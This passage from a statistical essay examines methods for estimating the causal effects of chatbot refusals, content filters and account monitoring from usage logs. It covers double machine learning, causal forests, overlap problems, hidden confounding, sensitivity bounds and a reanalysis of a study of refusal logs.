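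Clipping replaces any propensity beyond a limit with the limit itself. Karim uses limits of 0.025 and 0.975, which cap each weight at 40, and Kireyev uses 0.02 and 0.98. Every case stays in the analysis, and the target is nominally the same. However, a clipped propensity is deliberately wrong. According to the formula for the remaining outcome error, clipping a true propensity of 0.99 to 0.975 leaves 60% of any outcome error in place. If the true propensity is 0.999, 96% remains, so the estimate for those cases is little more than the outcome model's prediction.

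Trimming drops cases with extreme propensities. In the example, cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.9 would discard all 800 low-risk conversations, whose propensity is 0.05. The estimate would change from −5.0 to −17.0, and its standard error would grow from 6.7 to 10.5 points because far fewer conversations would remain. Crump, Hotz, Imbens and Mitnik proposed a better rule in 2009, which chooses the cut-offs that give the most precise estimate of the average effect among the remaining cases. In the example, this rule would keep every conversation.

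Young and Dillon applied this rule to the Microsoft data and got cut-offs of 0.026 and 0.974, which removed 32% of the computers. Without trimming, only the doubly robust estimator's interval contained the true effect. Young and Dillon could trim the randomised sample in the same way, so their estimates and their benchmark still described similar computers. An operator who trims a refusal log has no such benchmark and should at least report which users were dropped. These will often be the users whom the filter stops almost every time, and their reactions may be the reason for the study.

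Overlap weighting reduces the influence of extreme cases gradually. Treated cases get a weight of 1 − e(x) and untreated cases a weight of e(x), so no weight exceeds 1. This produces the same weighted average that the partially linear version of double machine learning targets, but with overlap weighting the analyst chooses that target explicitly. In the simulations by Yang and colleagues with 10% treated and poor overlap, overlap weighting had a root mean squared error of 0.20, and trimming at 0.05 reduced the doubly robust estimator's error from 2.31 to 0.25. These results make both remedies look better than they should, because every simulated case had the same effect, so changing the target population didn't change the average effect. With real safeguards, effects and propensities probably both vary with risk, so changing the population would probably change the average effect too.

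Automatic debiasing keeps the original question but estimates the weights directly. For the average effect, the ideal weight is α = D/e(x) − (1 − D)/(1 − e(x)). Waagepetersen, Risom and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-adapted Automatic Debiased Machine Learning*, explain that an analyst can find it without estimating e(x), by choosing the function α that minimises the average of

α(D, x)² − 2[α(1, x) − α(0, x)].

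If the untreated conversations among those with the same propensity e get a weight of −w, the part of the average that depends on w is (1 − e)w² − 2w, which is smallest when w = 1/(1 − e). Minimizing the average therefore gives the right weight without dividing by an estimated probability that might be close to zero.

Automatic debiasing is stable, but it still introduces some bias. Machine learning models usually penalise extreme values, and a penalty of 0.005w² changes the weight w from 1/(1 − e) to 1/(1 − e + 0.005). This shrinks a weight of 50 to 40, but a weight of 2 only to 1.98. Clipping has a similar effect and causes a similar bias, although where the penalty applies depends more on the data. Automatic debiasing also leaves the lower limit on the variance unchanged. Lechner and Mareckova suggest it for strong selection but did not include it in their simulations.

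The version by Waagepetersen and colleagues first summarises the features by predicting the outcome, then learns the weights from that summary. They prove that, in large samples, using such a summary gives a more precise estimate than using every feature if the summary keeps all the information about the outcome and drops information about the weights. This agrees with Clivio and colleagues and suggests that a log with rich text features needs better summaries as well as better weights.

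If some conversations have no counterparts, any estimate of the average effect depends on assumptions about them. *Estimating the average treatment effect under limited overlap via Polynomial Approximation* (2026) extrapolates from those that have counterparts. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) instead calculates how large the bias from trimming could be, given an assumption about how smoothly outcomes change with the features.

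The range can be wide without such an assumption. Suppose the average effect is −3 points in the 90% of a log with good overlap. In the other 10%, the filter always fires, and 10% of those users continue afterwards. Without the filter, anywhere from none to all of them might have continued, so the average effect on them could be anything from +10 to −90 points. The average effect across the whole log then lies between −1.7 and −11.7 points. An operator who reports −3 is assuming that the filter has the same average effect on users for whom it always fires as on everyone else.

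## What has been measured on real logs of chatbot refusals?

Real logs don't show the true effect of a safeguard, so estimates can't be checked against it, and most evidence about causal forests and double machine learning comes from theory and simulations. Kireyev's *RAW* appears to be the only published study that uses either method to estimate how refusals affect users. It applies double machine learning, but not causal forests, to conversations with 15 models from two public collections. No published study seems to compare the two methods on safeguard logs of any kind.

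### One prompt, two responses

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer the same prompt in another. If two users send identical prompts and the model refuses only one of them, the prompt cannot explain why the refused user left. In one of the GPT-4 Turbo logs, the same prompt appears word for word in ten conversations, and the model refused it nine times and answered it once.

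This makes unconfoundedness more believable here than for most safeguards. The refusals come from the models themselves, which presumably had little to go on but the text, whereas the commercial systems described earlier may also use account history. Relying on the models' own refusals also limits how far the results apply, because a classifier normally gives the same prompt the same score every time, so its decisions wouldn't provide this natural experiment.

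### How the study worked

The first collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, comes from a public demonstration site where visitors in 2023 could choose among many models. The second, WildChat, comes from a free chatbot that ran OpenAI's models, with logs from 2023 to 2025. Kireyev divides the two collections into 19 cells, which hold 354,127 conversations in total. Each cell contains one model's conversations from one set of logs. Some WildChat cells sample general traffic, and others oversample risky prompts. In every cell, the analysis keeps only conversations whose opening prompt scores above 0.01 on OpenAI's moderation scale, because those are the conversations where refusals occur.

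The 1,025 features are the moderation score and an embedding, 1,024 numbers that represent the prompt's meaning. An AI judge classifies whether the first reply was a refusal. Boosted trees with five-fold cross-fitting then predict refusal and continuation, and the doubly robust score for the effect on the treated combines these predictions.

Kireyev compares the result with three other estimates:

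- Score matching pairs each refused conversation with an answered one that has a similar moderation score.
- Embedding matching also requires the two prompts to be similar in meaning.
- Trimming repeats the main analysis using only propensities from 0.1 to 0.9.

The median difference from the main estimate was 1.0 points for trimming, 1.2 for embedding matching and 4.4 for score matching. Score matching differs more because it can pair prompts on unrelated topics. For Vicuna-33b, it gave an estimate of −32.8 points, compared with −11.9 for the main estimate. All four estimates assume unconfoundedness, so their agreement is not evidence that the assumption holds.

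The main results include only cells with at least 500 refused conversations, an effective sample size of at least 100 among those conversations after weighting, and a 95% interval no wider than 12 points. Thirteen of the 19 cells met these criteria. Five of the others had too few refusals, and the sixth, Llama-2-13b-chat, had too wide an interval.

### What refusals cost

The table shows the 13 cells. AUC measures how predictable refusals are. It is the chance that the propensity model gives a higher propensity to a random refused conversation than to a random answered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect prediction.

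| Model | Logs | Share refused | AUC | Effect on continuation, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-13b, untuned | LMSYS | 24% | 0.62 | +0.3 (−1.2 to +1.8) |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | 24% | 0.83 | −7.1 (−12.7 to −1.4) |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | 8% | 0.87 | −11.9 (−16.0 to −7.7) |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | 37% | 0.77 | −3.1 (−6.4 to +0.2) |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | 9% | 0.88 | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) |
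| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, general | 13% | 0.89 | −1.0 (−2.4 to +0.4) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, risky | 9% | 0.94 | +8.2 (−5.9 to +22.2) |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | 13% | 0.90 | −2.9 (−4.4 to −1.5) |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, risky | 4% | 0.92 | −4.9 (−11.5 to +1.8) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, risky | 14% | 0.95 | −0.2 (−0.7 to +0.3) |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | WildChat, risky | 4% | 0.89 | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) |
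| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | WildChat, risky | 16% | 0.90 | −13.4 (−19.7 to −7.1) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | WildChat, risky | 9% | 0.92 | −9.8 (−14.8 to −4.9) |

In seven of the 13 cells, refusals clearly lowered continuation, by about 3 to 17 points. The intervals for the other six cells include zero. Joint intervals, which extend about 2.9 standard errors on either side, would still exclude zero for all of the seven losses except Vicuna-13b's.

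Adjusting for the prompt sometimes made a large difference. Users whom Koala-13b refused continued 21 points less often than users it answered, but after adjustment the estimated effect of refusal was a drop of 3.1 points. On risky traffic, users whom GPT-4o-mini refused continued 2 points more often than users it answered, but after adjustment refusal was estimated to reduce continuation by 4.9 points.

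Kireyev also describes the loss as shrinking over three successive GPT-4 releases, from 17.4 to 13.4 to 9.8 points. The decline could easily be chance, since the first and last estimates differ by 7.6 points with a standard error of about 6. The releases also served different users in different months.

### GPT-4o on two kinds of traffic

GPT-4o's refusals reduced continuation by 7.6 points on general traffic but only 2.9 on risky traffic. Kireyev concludes that the size of this effect depends on the users as well as the model. If so, operators could not look up an estimate for a model and apply it to their own products.

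The conclusion is plausible, but this comparison only weakly supports it. If the two estimates are independent, the difference of 4.7 points has a standard error of about 2.6, so its 95% interval is roughly −0.5 to +9.9. Trimming and embedding matching also show a larger loss on general traffic, but they use the same conversations. For GPT-4o-mini the pattern is reversed, with an estimated loss of 1.0 points on general traffic and 4.9 on risky traffic, although neither is distinguishable from zero.

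The names of the two samples are also misleading. Both analyses drop prompts with moderation scores of 0.01 or below, and the remaining prompts were slightly riskier in the general sample than in the risky one, with median scores of 0.18 and 0.14. Greater risk in the risky sample therefore can't be the explanation.

These are still averages over everyone the model refused in each sample. The study does not estimate separate effects for groups such as new and returning users. WildChat records a hash of each user's IP address, so an analyst could roughly separate new from returning users and average the existing scores within each group.

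### Where the estimates break down

Two of the excluded models gave the most negative estimates. The intervals here treat conversations as independent:

| | Llama-2-13b-chat | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share refused | 68% | 49% |
| Refused and answered conversations | 1,608 and 757 | 375 and 384 |
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Raw gap, in points | −16 | −11 |
| Main estimate (95% interval) | −24.5 (−36.1 to −12.9) | −25.1 (−53.4 to +3.2) |
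| After trimming | −18.0 | −12.6 |

For most models, adjustment shrank the raw gap, but for Llama-2-13b-chat it made the gap larger. Kireyev attributes this to extrapolation. The outcome model had to use answered conversations to predict what refused users would have done, and those conversations were unlike theirs. Trimming removes the worst cases and brings both estimates closer to the raw gap. But it drops the conversations that Llama-2-13b-chat was most certain to refuse, so the −18.0 is not a corrected estimate for everyone that model refused.

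A high AUC alone does not explain the failure. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo has the same AUC as Llama-2-13b-chat, yet trimming changed the GPT-4 Turbo estimate only from −13.4 to −14.4. The main difference between the models is how often they refuse. If the log-odds of refusal followed one bell curve among refused conversations and another of equal width among answered ones, with an AUC of 0.90, then 11% of refused conversations would have propensities above 0.9 at GPT-4 Turbo's refusal rate, compared with 54% at Llama-2-13b-chat's.

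Claude-1's refusals were less predictable than those in any WildChat cell in the main table, so its problem was probably sample size. It had fewer than 400 answered conversations, which is very few for an outcome model with 1,025 features.

### How selective are the logs?

The nine WildChat cells in the main table have AUCs from 0.88 to 0.95. To see how severe that is, it helps to compare them with simulations in which Lechner and Mareckova tested double machine learning and both kinds of causal forest on data with known effects and strong selection. They measure selection with R², the share of variation that the features explain, so the two scales need converting. If half of all cases are treated and the features' combined influence is roughly normal,

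AUC = 1/2 + (2/π) arcsin(√(R²/2)).

Here R² refers to the hidden index that decides treatment, which is the sum of the features' influence and random noise. In the strong case, the features' part has a variance of 1.95 and the noise has a variance of 1, so R² is 1.95/2.95, or 66%, and the formula gives an AUC of about 0.89. Lechner and Mareckova give an R² of about 42% for this case, but that figure describes how well a machine learning model predicts treatment itself, which is a yes-or-no outcome and therefore harder to fit than the index. A fitted model with that R² would have an AUC of about 0.87. Putting 42% into the formula would give an AUC of 0.80, which would wrongly make the refusal logs look much more selective than the simulations.

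The strong simulations are therefore about as selective as a typical GPT cell. With 10,000 cases, their 95% intervals for the average effect contained the true value 28% of the time for double machine learning, 46% for the generalized random forest and 96% for the modified causal forest.

The 28% does not apply directly to the refusal study, because half of the simulated cases were treated, compared with 4% to 16% of conversations in these cells. The study also estimates the effect on the treated, which needs comparisons only for refused conversations. Under the same bell-curve assumption and an AUC of 0.90, 38% of treated cases have propensities above 0.9 when half of all cases are treated, but only 6% when a tenth are. Having fewer extreme propensities makes estimation easier on the logs than in the simulation, but the logs also have 1,025 features instead of 20, which makes it harder,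 and those features may not include every confounder. Nobody knows how often intervals like the study's would contain the true effect.

### A few heavy users

Many people in these logs repeatedly sent the same prompt or slight variations of it. Kireyev therefore clusters standard errors by user, which means adding up each user's scores and then measuring how much the totals vary between users. WildChat has no account names, so each IP address counts as one user.

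Clustering by address increased GPT-3.5 Turbo's standard error by a factor of 6.55. Its interval had run from +6.0 to +10.3, which would have meant that refusals make people continue more. After clustering, it ran from −5.9 to +22.2. Cutting the number of conversations from 29,936 to about 700, a factor of 43, would have widened the interval by the same amount. The log contains 10,130 addresses, with an average of three conversations each. If every address had sent exactly three identical conversations, the standard error would have grown by a factor of just 1.7, so a few very heavy users must account for most of the uncertainty.

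Persistent users probably also explain the positive estimate. In this cell, 78% of the non-blank messages that followed a refusal pressed the refused request again, and 41% of all follow-up messages were blank. Both count as continuing in the study. When Kireyev matched refused conversations only with answered ones from other addresses, the estimate fell from +7.0 to +1.9. This kind of continuation is hardly a success for an operator, and it may be what the refusal was meant to prevent.

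Clustering also weakens some of the other results. Kireyev applied the 12-point limit on interval width before clustering. Four of the 13 main cells would exceed it after clustering, including two of the three GPT-4 releases. The interval for the March 2023 release is nearly 22 points wide, almost as wide as the one that led to Llama-2-13b-chat's exclusion.

The LMSYS logs do not identify users, so Kireyev groups nearly identical prompts instead, which hardly changes the intervals. But clustering by user made the interval for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo about five times as wide, and LMSYS may have had similarly heavy users. The losses for the two Vicuna models are therefore less certain than they look.

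Clustering also doesn't correct for interference, such as users abandoning a refused conversation and getting an answer in a new one. In the three largest risky cells, both conversations came from the same address in 77% to 84% of embedding-matched pairs. If such retries caused most of the measured losses, pairing different users should reduce them. When different users were paired, the matched estimates for the two GPT-4 Turbo versions became more negative, going from −11.9 to −27.6 and from −3.8 to −10.1. The new pairs were less alike, so the sizes aren't comparable, but the results suggest that retries did not cause the losses.

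### Hidden confounders and wrong labels

Kireyev also calculates how much an unrecorded factor would have to change the odds of refusal within matched pairs to explain away each result. In six of the 13 cells, the factor would have to more than triple those odds. The largest change required is 6.34-fold, for the March 2023 release of GPT-4.

These figures are probably too optimistic. The calculation treats pairs as independent, although many involve the same users. For two of the six cells, Koala-13b and GPT-4o-mini on general traffic, the high figures apply to large losses estimated by score matching, but the main estimates, which come from a better estimator, are indistinguishable from zero.

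The refusal labels are another source of error. Kireyev repeated the analysis with a second judge, WildGuard, which agreed with the first on 89% of replies. The estimates for the three GPT-4 releases became −13.8, −11.8 and −6.8 points, so those losses appear under both judges. Vicuna-13b's loss shrank from 7.1 points to 1.8 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. For GPT-4o-mini on general traffic, WildGuard classified as answers 82% of the replies that the first judge had labeled refusals.

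Judges can disagree this much because many replies decline part of a request and help with the rest. Estimates of how common refusals are also vary widely. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found refusals in about 2.5% of sampled LMSYS responses and fewer than 1% in WildChat. Kireyev's labels give 6% to 22% for individual LMSYS models and 2% to 6% for models on general WildChat traffic. Kireyev's rates may be higher partly because they include replies in which the model says it is unable to do something.

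### Replaying the prompt

The prompt that appeared in ten conversations also shows a weakness in the propensity model. The chatbot refused it nine times, which suggests a propensity near 0.9, but the fitted propensities for two of those conversations were 0.56 and 0.50. The 0.50 belongs to the one conversation the chatbot answered. The estimate of the effect on the treated weights answered conversations in proportion to e(x)/(1 − e(x)), where e(x) is the propensity. This ratio is 1 at a propensity of 0.5 and 9 at 0.9, so the answered conversation may have had about a ninth of the influence it should have had.

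The two fitted values also differ even though the prompts are identical, so the conversations must have been in different folds. In most matched pairs, both conversations come from the same address, so many users' conversations were probably also split across folds, which weakens the cross-fitting.

*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) proposes a way to avoid fitting a propensity model. The analyst sends each logged prompt and its context back to the same model several times and counts how often the response has the feature of interest. The paper's examples include friendliness and factual content, but the method would work the same way for refusals. Alternatively, the company can log one extra response that the user never sees, along with the ratio of the two responses' probabilities.

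This is a better use of the natural experiment because, once the exact prompt and context are fixed, only the random draw determines which response the user gets. Hidden differences between users therefore cannot confound the comparison, and the analyst doesn't have to rely on an embedding to capture everything relevant in the text. If a prompt's true propensity is 0.9, 20 replays would estimate it with a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

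The method needs the original model with the same settings and instructions, so it can't be used once the company retires that model. It also can't create overlap where there is none. If the model refuses all 20 replays, the analyst learns that the prompt offers almost no comparison between refusals and answers, which is still more useful than a fitted propensity of 0.56. As in Kireyev's study, the method estimates the effect of the model's usual mix of refusals.

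### What experiments add

Several experiments have tested how people react to refusals. They can't confirm the estimates from logs because they measure opinions rather than whether users leave, but random assignment lets them separate the effects of factors that occur together in logs.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people 18 questions each, with correct answers, wrong answers and, for most participants, two or four refusals. People rated wrong answers as less accurate than correct ones, but were more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals. Among people who saw two refusals, adding a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. Among those who saw four, the increase was only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance. The reasons given were missing or conflicting information, so people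 might react differently to a refusal on safety grounds.

In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 participants read a potentially harmful request, imagined a harmless or malicious motive for it, and rated the reply. Giving general information without usable details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The imagined motive made little difference, but that may not hold for real attackers, who need the details and have a reason to keep trying.

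The logs offer some evidence that the wording of a refusal matters. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, Kireyev estimated a loss of 16.6 points from short refusals and 9.6 from long ones. But the intervals around these estimates overlap, and the model may give short and long refusals to different kinds of prompts.

Refusals can also hurt users in ways that continuation does not measure. In interviews about mental health support for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), people described refusals that misread their intent. One had been talking about ageing and alcohol when the chatbot told them to see a doctor. Another found a deflection insulting. Participants wanted a chance to explain what they meant before the chatbot closed the subject.

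The most relevant experiment on group effects is by Nahar and colleagues. Refusals did not change the average overall rating of the system, but among people with a strong dislike of uncertainty, systems that refused scored 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale than the system that never refused. Usage logs do not record how people feel about uncertainty, so neither double machine learning nor a causal forest could detect this difference unless a recorded feature correlated with that dislike.

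## What if the logs leave out a cause or an outcome that matters?

Double machine learning and causal forests adjust only for features in the log. If the log omits a confounder, both methods estimate the same wrong quantity, so their agreement is not evidence that the log includes every confounder.

Suppose a company puts some accounts in a closer monitoring tier, partly because of tips from other companies that never reach the usage log. Take 10,000 new accounts with identical recorded features. The owners of 1,000 of them intend to misuse the model, and the tips lead the company to monitor 60% of those accounts but only 10% of the rest. Monitoring reduces misuse over the next month in both groups:

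| | Intend misuse | Others | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Monitored | 600 | 900 | 1,500 |
| Misuse among monitored accounts | 30% | 1% | 12.6% |
| Misuse among unmonitored accounts | 40% | 2% | 3.8% |
| Difference, in points | −10 | −1 | +8.8 |

The analyst sees only the last column. Monitoring lowers misuse among the monitored accounts by 4.6 points on average, but it appears to raise misuse by 8.8 points.

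Neither method can correct this. Every account has the same recorded features and a propensity of 0.15, so overlap is excellent. Double machine learning makes the same predictions for every account and estimates an effect of +8.8. A causal forest has no features to split on, so it gives the same estimate. The 95% interval runs from about +7.1 to +10.5, far from the true effect of −4.6.

Estimates of group effects can mislead even more. Suppose that only 1% of established accounts intend misuse, and everything else is the same. The estimates would be +8.8 points for new accounts and +0.5 for established ones, but the true effects on monitored accounts are −4.6 and −1.5. An operator who trusted these estimates would remove monitoring first from the accounts where it prevents the most misuse.

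Recorded features that partly reflect a hidden cause may not help much. *Everything under control* (Brignoli, de Mey and Gardebroek, 2024) simulated a farm subsidy using records of 81,834 European farms. The study built two hidden confounders from recorded variables plus random noise, then gave each method those recorded variables. This reduced the error in some simpler settings, but no method was reliable. A causal forest with well-chosen features performed best in large samples but failed under hidden confounding. The forest's average effects came from doubly robust scores, so double machine learning has the same weakness.

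### Comparing logs with trials on Facebook

Two studies at Facebook used randomised trials to check how much hidden confounding remains in a rich platform log, and they reached very different conclusions.

*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) used 663 randomised comparisons from American advertising campaigns, with 1,673 measured outcomes. Facebook had randomly split each campaign's audience into a test group that could see the ad and a control group that could not. In the median experiment, 77% of the test group saw it. For the log-based estimates, the researchers set the control group aside and compared test-group users who saw the ad with those who did not. They adjusted for more than 5,000 features, using deep learning for the nuisance models and three-fold cross-fitting.

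The table shows the median lift, the percentage by which an ad raised the rate of some action among users who saw it. Matching here means comparing users with similar propensities.

| Action | Trial | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

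Double machine learning's estimates were statistically indistinguishable from the trial's for only 415 of the 1,673 outcomes, or 25%. Adjustment was more accurate than the raw comparison about four times in five, and it removed at least 80% of the bias for 20% of early outcomes, 42% of middle ones and 31% of late ones. But an advertiser without a trial could not have known which estimates were accurate.

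Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, studied whether seeing a friend share a link makes a user share it too. Facebook randomly withheld some of these posts, which gave them 220 million experimental observations. Users shared 0.130% of the links they saw friends share, against 0.019% of the links Facebook withheld, so exposure made sharing 6.8 times as likely. The researchers then replaced the experimental control group with 677 million ordinary cases in which users had not seen the friend's post:

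| Adjustment | Estimated ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5 |
| Basic account features and activity | 20.0 |
| The same, plus past sharing from the same website | 8.8 |
| The same, plus past sharing from 3,703 other websites | 7.4 |
| Trial | 6.8 |

Adjusting for past sharing from the same website accounted for most of the reduction in bias. Adjustment that included this variable removed 91% of the bias, and adjustment for the full set of features removed 97%. Eckles and Bakshy used propensity score stratification, a simpler method than double machine learning, so the better result did not come from a more advanced estimator.

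The link and advertising results differ partly because the same percentage error in the rate without exposure distorts a small effect more than a large one. The best model in the link study underestimated sharing without exposure by 9%, which moved the ratio only from 6.8 to 7.4. If an ad truly raised purchases by 5%, the same 9% error would produce an estimated lift of 15%, three times the true lift. Estimates for safeguards with small effects need the same caution. But the advertising studies also had larger errors in the rate itself. At the median lifts in the table, double machine learning would be underestimating the rate without ads by roughly 15% to 30%.

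The rest of the difference probably comes from how people came to see the links or ads. People see links from friends who share their tastes, and months of past sharing measure those tastes well because they last. Facebook chooses ads through repeated auctions, using predictions that it keeps updating. Gordon and colleagues had up to a month of past purchases and similar actions, but most of their other features dated from the Sunday before the campaign, and they had Facebook's prediction only from each user's first auction. They blame the missing auction data more than the statistical model. Extreme propensities are a less likely explanation, since their propensity models had a median AUC of 0.76, well below the 0.88 to 0.95 in the WildChat refusal logs.

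Adjusting for past behaviour also helps less when that behaviour is rare. For the least popular fifth of websites, Eckles and Bakshy found that all the adjustments left about the same amount of bias, because hardly anyone had shared from those sites before. A new kind of misuse would pose the same problem.

A monitoring tier based on months of account history resembles the link study, while a classifier that reacts to the current conversation resembles the ad auction unless the log keeps the classifier's input. Gordon and colleagues doubt that platforms could justify the cost of storing every auction, but saving a classifier's score and version with each request should be far cheaper. Starting to save them now would help an operator estimate the safeguard's effect later.

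### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change a conclusion. It cannot detect a hidden confounder, but it lets people who know the safeguard debate whether one that strong is plausible, rather than only whether one exists.

Rosenbaum's 1987 method suits matched pairs and allows for a hidden factor that could make the odds of treatment up to Γ times higher for one member of a pair than for the other. Suppose an analyst pairs refused conversations with similar answered ones, and in 400 pairs exactly one of the two users continues. In 240 of these pairs, or 60%, the user who got an answer is the one who continues. If refusals had no effect and there were no hidden factor, that number should be close to 200.

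With a hidden factor of strength Γ, the expected share could be as high as Γ/(1 + Γ) even if refusals had no effect. At Γ = 1.5 that is 60%, so the factor alone could produce the whole result. The result stops being statistically significant at about Γ = 1.27 (one-sided 5% test). These are worst cases, in which the factor also predicts almost perfectly which user continues. Kireyev's bounds for the refusal study are of this type.

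For a single group, the analyst uses only that group's pairs. If the group has 40 informative pairs and the answered user continued in 24, a factor of 1.5 could explain the whole result. But with so few pairs, the result is not significant even if there is no hidden confounding. A small group can therefore fail the test because of its size, regardless of how much confounding it has.

Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, derive bounds that fit double machine learning more directly. For the effect on the treated, the bias is at most

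S × √(R² × G).

- R² is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that the hidden factor explains, after accounting for treatment and the recorded features.
- G is the proportional increase in the average odds of treatment, e/(1 − e), when the propensity also takes the hidden factor into account.
- S comes from the log. It equals √(V × O)/p, where V is the average remaining variance of the outcome, O is the average odds based on recorded features, and p is the share treated.

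In the monitoring example, V is 0.0475, O is 0.176 and p is 0.15, so S is 0.61. Intent explains 18% of the remaining variation in misuse and raises the average odds of monitoring from 0.176 to 0.25, an increase of 42%. The bound is therefore 0.61 × √(0.18 × 0.42), or about 17 points. The actual bias is 13.4 points, the gap between +8.8 and −4.6. It is smaller because the bound assumes that the errors from omitting intent in the two predictions have a correlation of 1, and here the correlation is 0.8.

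A real analyst would know S but would have to guess R² and G. Guessing 10% for each gives a bound of 6.1 points, so the effect would seem to lie between +2.7 and +14.9 before allowing for chance. The analyst would wrongly conclude that monitoring raises misuse even under hidden confounding. Setting R² to its maximum of 1 instead of guessing avoids this mistake but leaves little to conclude, because any factor that raised the average odds by just over 2% could then account for the entire +8.8.

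Chernozhukov and colleagues suggest comparing the hidden factor with recorded ones. For example, an analyst could leave past violations out of the models, see how much predictive power they lose, and ask whether intent could matter twice as much as past violations do. This is a sensible starting point, but it will give analysts too much confidence if every recorded feature is a poor guide to intent.

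They also argue that limits on the odds for every case assume more than necessary. In the example, malicious intent raises an account's odds of being monitored 8.5-fold, although the average odds rise by only 42%. Combined with the recorded data, a limit of 8.5 on each account would allow G to be as high as about 1.0, more than twice its true value. A direct limit on the average gives tighter bounds, but an 8.5-fold limit may be easier to discuss with the people who run the monitoring system.

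The bounds apply to a single group if the analyst recalculates S from that group's cases and judges R² and G for that group. For instance, tips may concern mostly new accounts, so a value of R² or G that suits established accounts could be far too low for new ones. When the analyst compares two groups, the worst-case biases add up. If each estimate could be off by 6 points, their difference could be off by 12. The same bounds apply to the generalized random forest, because its group effects estimate the same quantity.

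Strong selection also increases the bias that hidden confounding can cause. If every case has the same propensity e, then S is √V/√(e(1 − e)), which is 2√V when e is 0.5 and 7.1√V when e is 0.98. A hidden factor with the same R² and G could therefore cause more than three times as much bias at 0.98 as at 0.5.

### Other checks within the log

A negative control is a comparison where the true effect must be zero. For the monitoring tier, an analyst might use failed card payments in the week before monitoring began. Monitoring could not have caused these failures, but people planning misuse may have more of them because they use stolen cards. If the adjusted analysis still shows more failures among monitored users, a confounder probably remains. The analyst must not adjust for the failures themselves, since that would force the difference towards zero.

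A treatment can also serve as a negative control. If the company assigned accounts to the tier during an outage when no monitoring took place, any apparent effect on those accounts must come from selection. The company can run either check within each group, which matters because confounding may be concentrated in one of them. Finding no effect is reassuring only if the negative control shares the hidden cause. If there is an apparent effect, it can't be used to correct the estimate exactly, because intent might affect payments much more or much less than it affects misuse.

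Another option is to follow the same accounts over time. Paschalidis and colleagues assume that a few account traits, combined with a few shocks at each point in time, capture all the hidden confounders. That assumption might hold when malicious intent is stable, but it is less plausible for an account stolen halfway through the month. Their method also doesn't suit safeguards that respond to past conduct.

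### When blocking hides the outcome

Some safeguards also hide the outcome. If a filter blocks a request, there is no answer to review, so reviewers can assess harm only for requests that got through. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem.

In the log of 1,000 conversations, the filter stopped 180 high-risk conversations and missed 20. Suppose reviewers find that four of the answers in the 20 missed conversations were harmful. If the filter missed those conversations at random, it prevented about 36 harmful answers (20% of 180). But it may have missed them because an attached file made them look innocent, and then the blocked requests would be more likely to lead to harmful answers. If the odds of harm were three times as high for the blocked requests, 43% of the answers to them would have been harmful, and the filter would have prevented 77. The small sample adds more uncertainty,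 since four harmful answers out of 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 44%.

The harm that blocked requests would have caused is a missing potential outcome like any other, so a more flexible model cannot recover it from the logs.

*Double machine learning for causal inference in a multivariate sample selection model* deals with a related problem, in which analysts see the outcome only for some cases. The classic example is wages, which exist only for people with jobs. The estimator predicts each case's chance of having a visible outcome and includes that chance among the features. This lets it adjust for hidden factors that affect both the outcome and whether anyone sees it. It relies on several assumptions:

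- Treatment is unconfounded given the recorded features, so the method does not solve the monitoring problem above.
- Some recorded variable changes the chance of seeing the outcome but is otherwise unrelated to it. In a survey, this might be the interviewer's age.
- Among comparable cases with visible outcomes, some are treated and some are not.
- To estimate effects for everyone, each kind of case must have some chance of a visible outcome under either treatment, and the average effect must be the same for comparable cases with and without visible outcomes.

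In its simulations with 10,000 cases, the true average effect was 1. The new estimator averaged 1.005, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect 97% of the time. Ordinary double machine learning, applied only to cases with visible outcomes, averaged 0.616, and none of its intervals contained the true effect. The simulations satisfied the assumptions by design.

A log of outright blocks can't satisfy these conditions, because a blocked request never has an answer to judge and so has zero chance of a visible outcome. Restricting the question to requests with visible outcomes doesn't help, because none of those requests were blocked.

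Fallbacks are more promising because the weaker model's answer can be judged too. If reviewers check only some answers from each model, their workload could serve as the variable that changes which answers get checked. This would fail during a wave of attacks, which would make reviewers busier and answers more harmful at the same time. Choosing the answers to review at random would be safer.

The assumption of equal effects is also doubtful if users report the worst answers and reviewers check those first. The standard version of the estimator needs smooth models for the outcome and treatment, so it can't use ordinary random forests or boosted trees. A version without this requirement had a root mean squared error of 0.108 in the same simulations, compared with 0.039 for the standard version.

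A company could take a random sample of blocked requests, generate answers to them in a secure system, and have reviewers judge how dangerous the answers are. Users would never see the answers, so this would avoid the risk of randomly letting some blocked requests through. It would not show what users would have done with the answers, or whether they found the same information elsewhere.

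## What can be estimated when the safeguard follows a fixed threshold?

Many filters block every request that scores above a fixed cutoff. The one in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) blocks prompts with a harmfulness score above 0.50. It reduced the number of harmful test prompts answered from 349 to 2 out of 520, but raised the number of harmless prompts refused from 3 to 27 out of 250.

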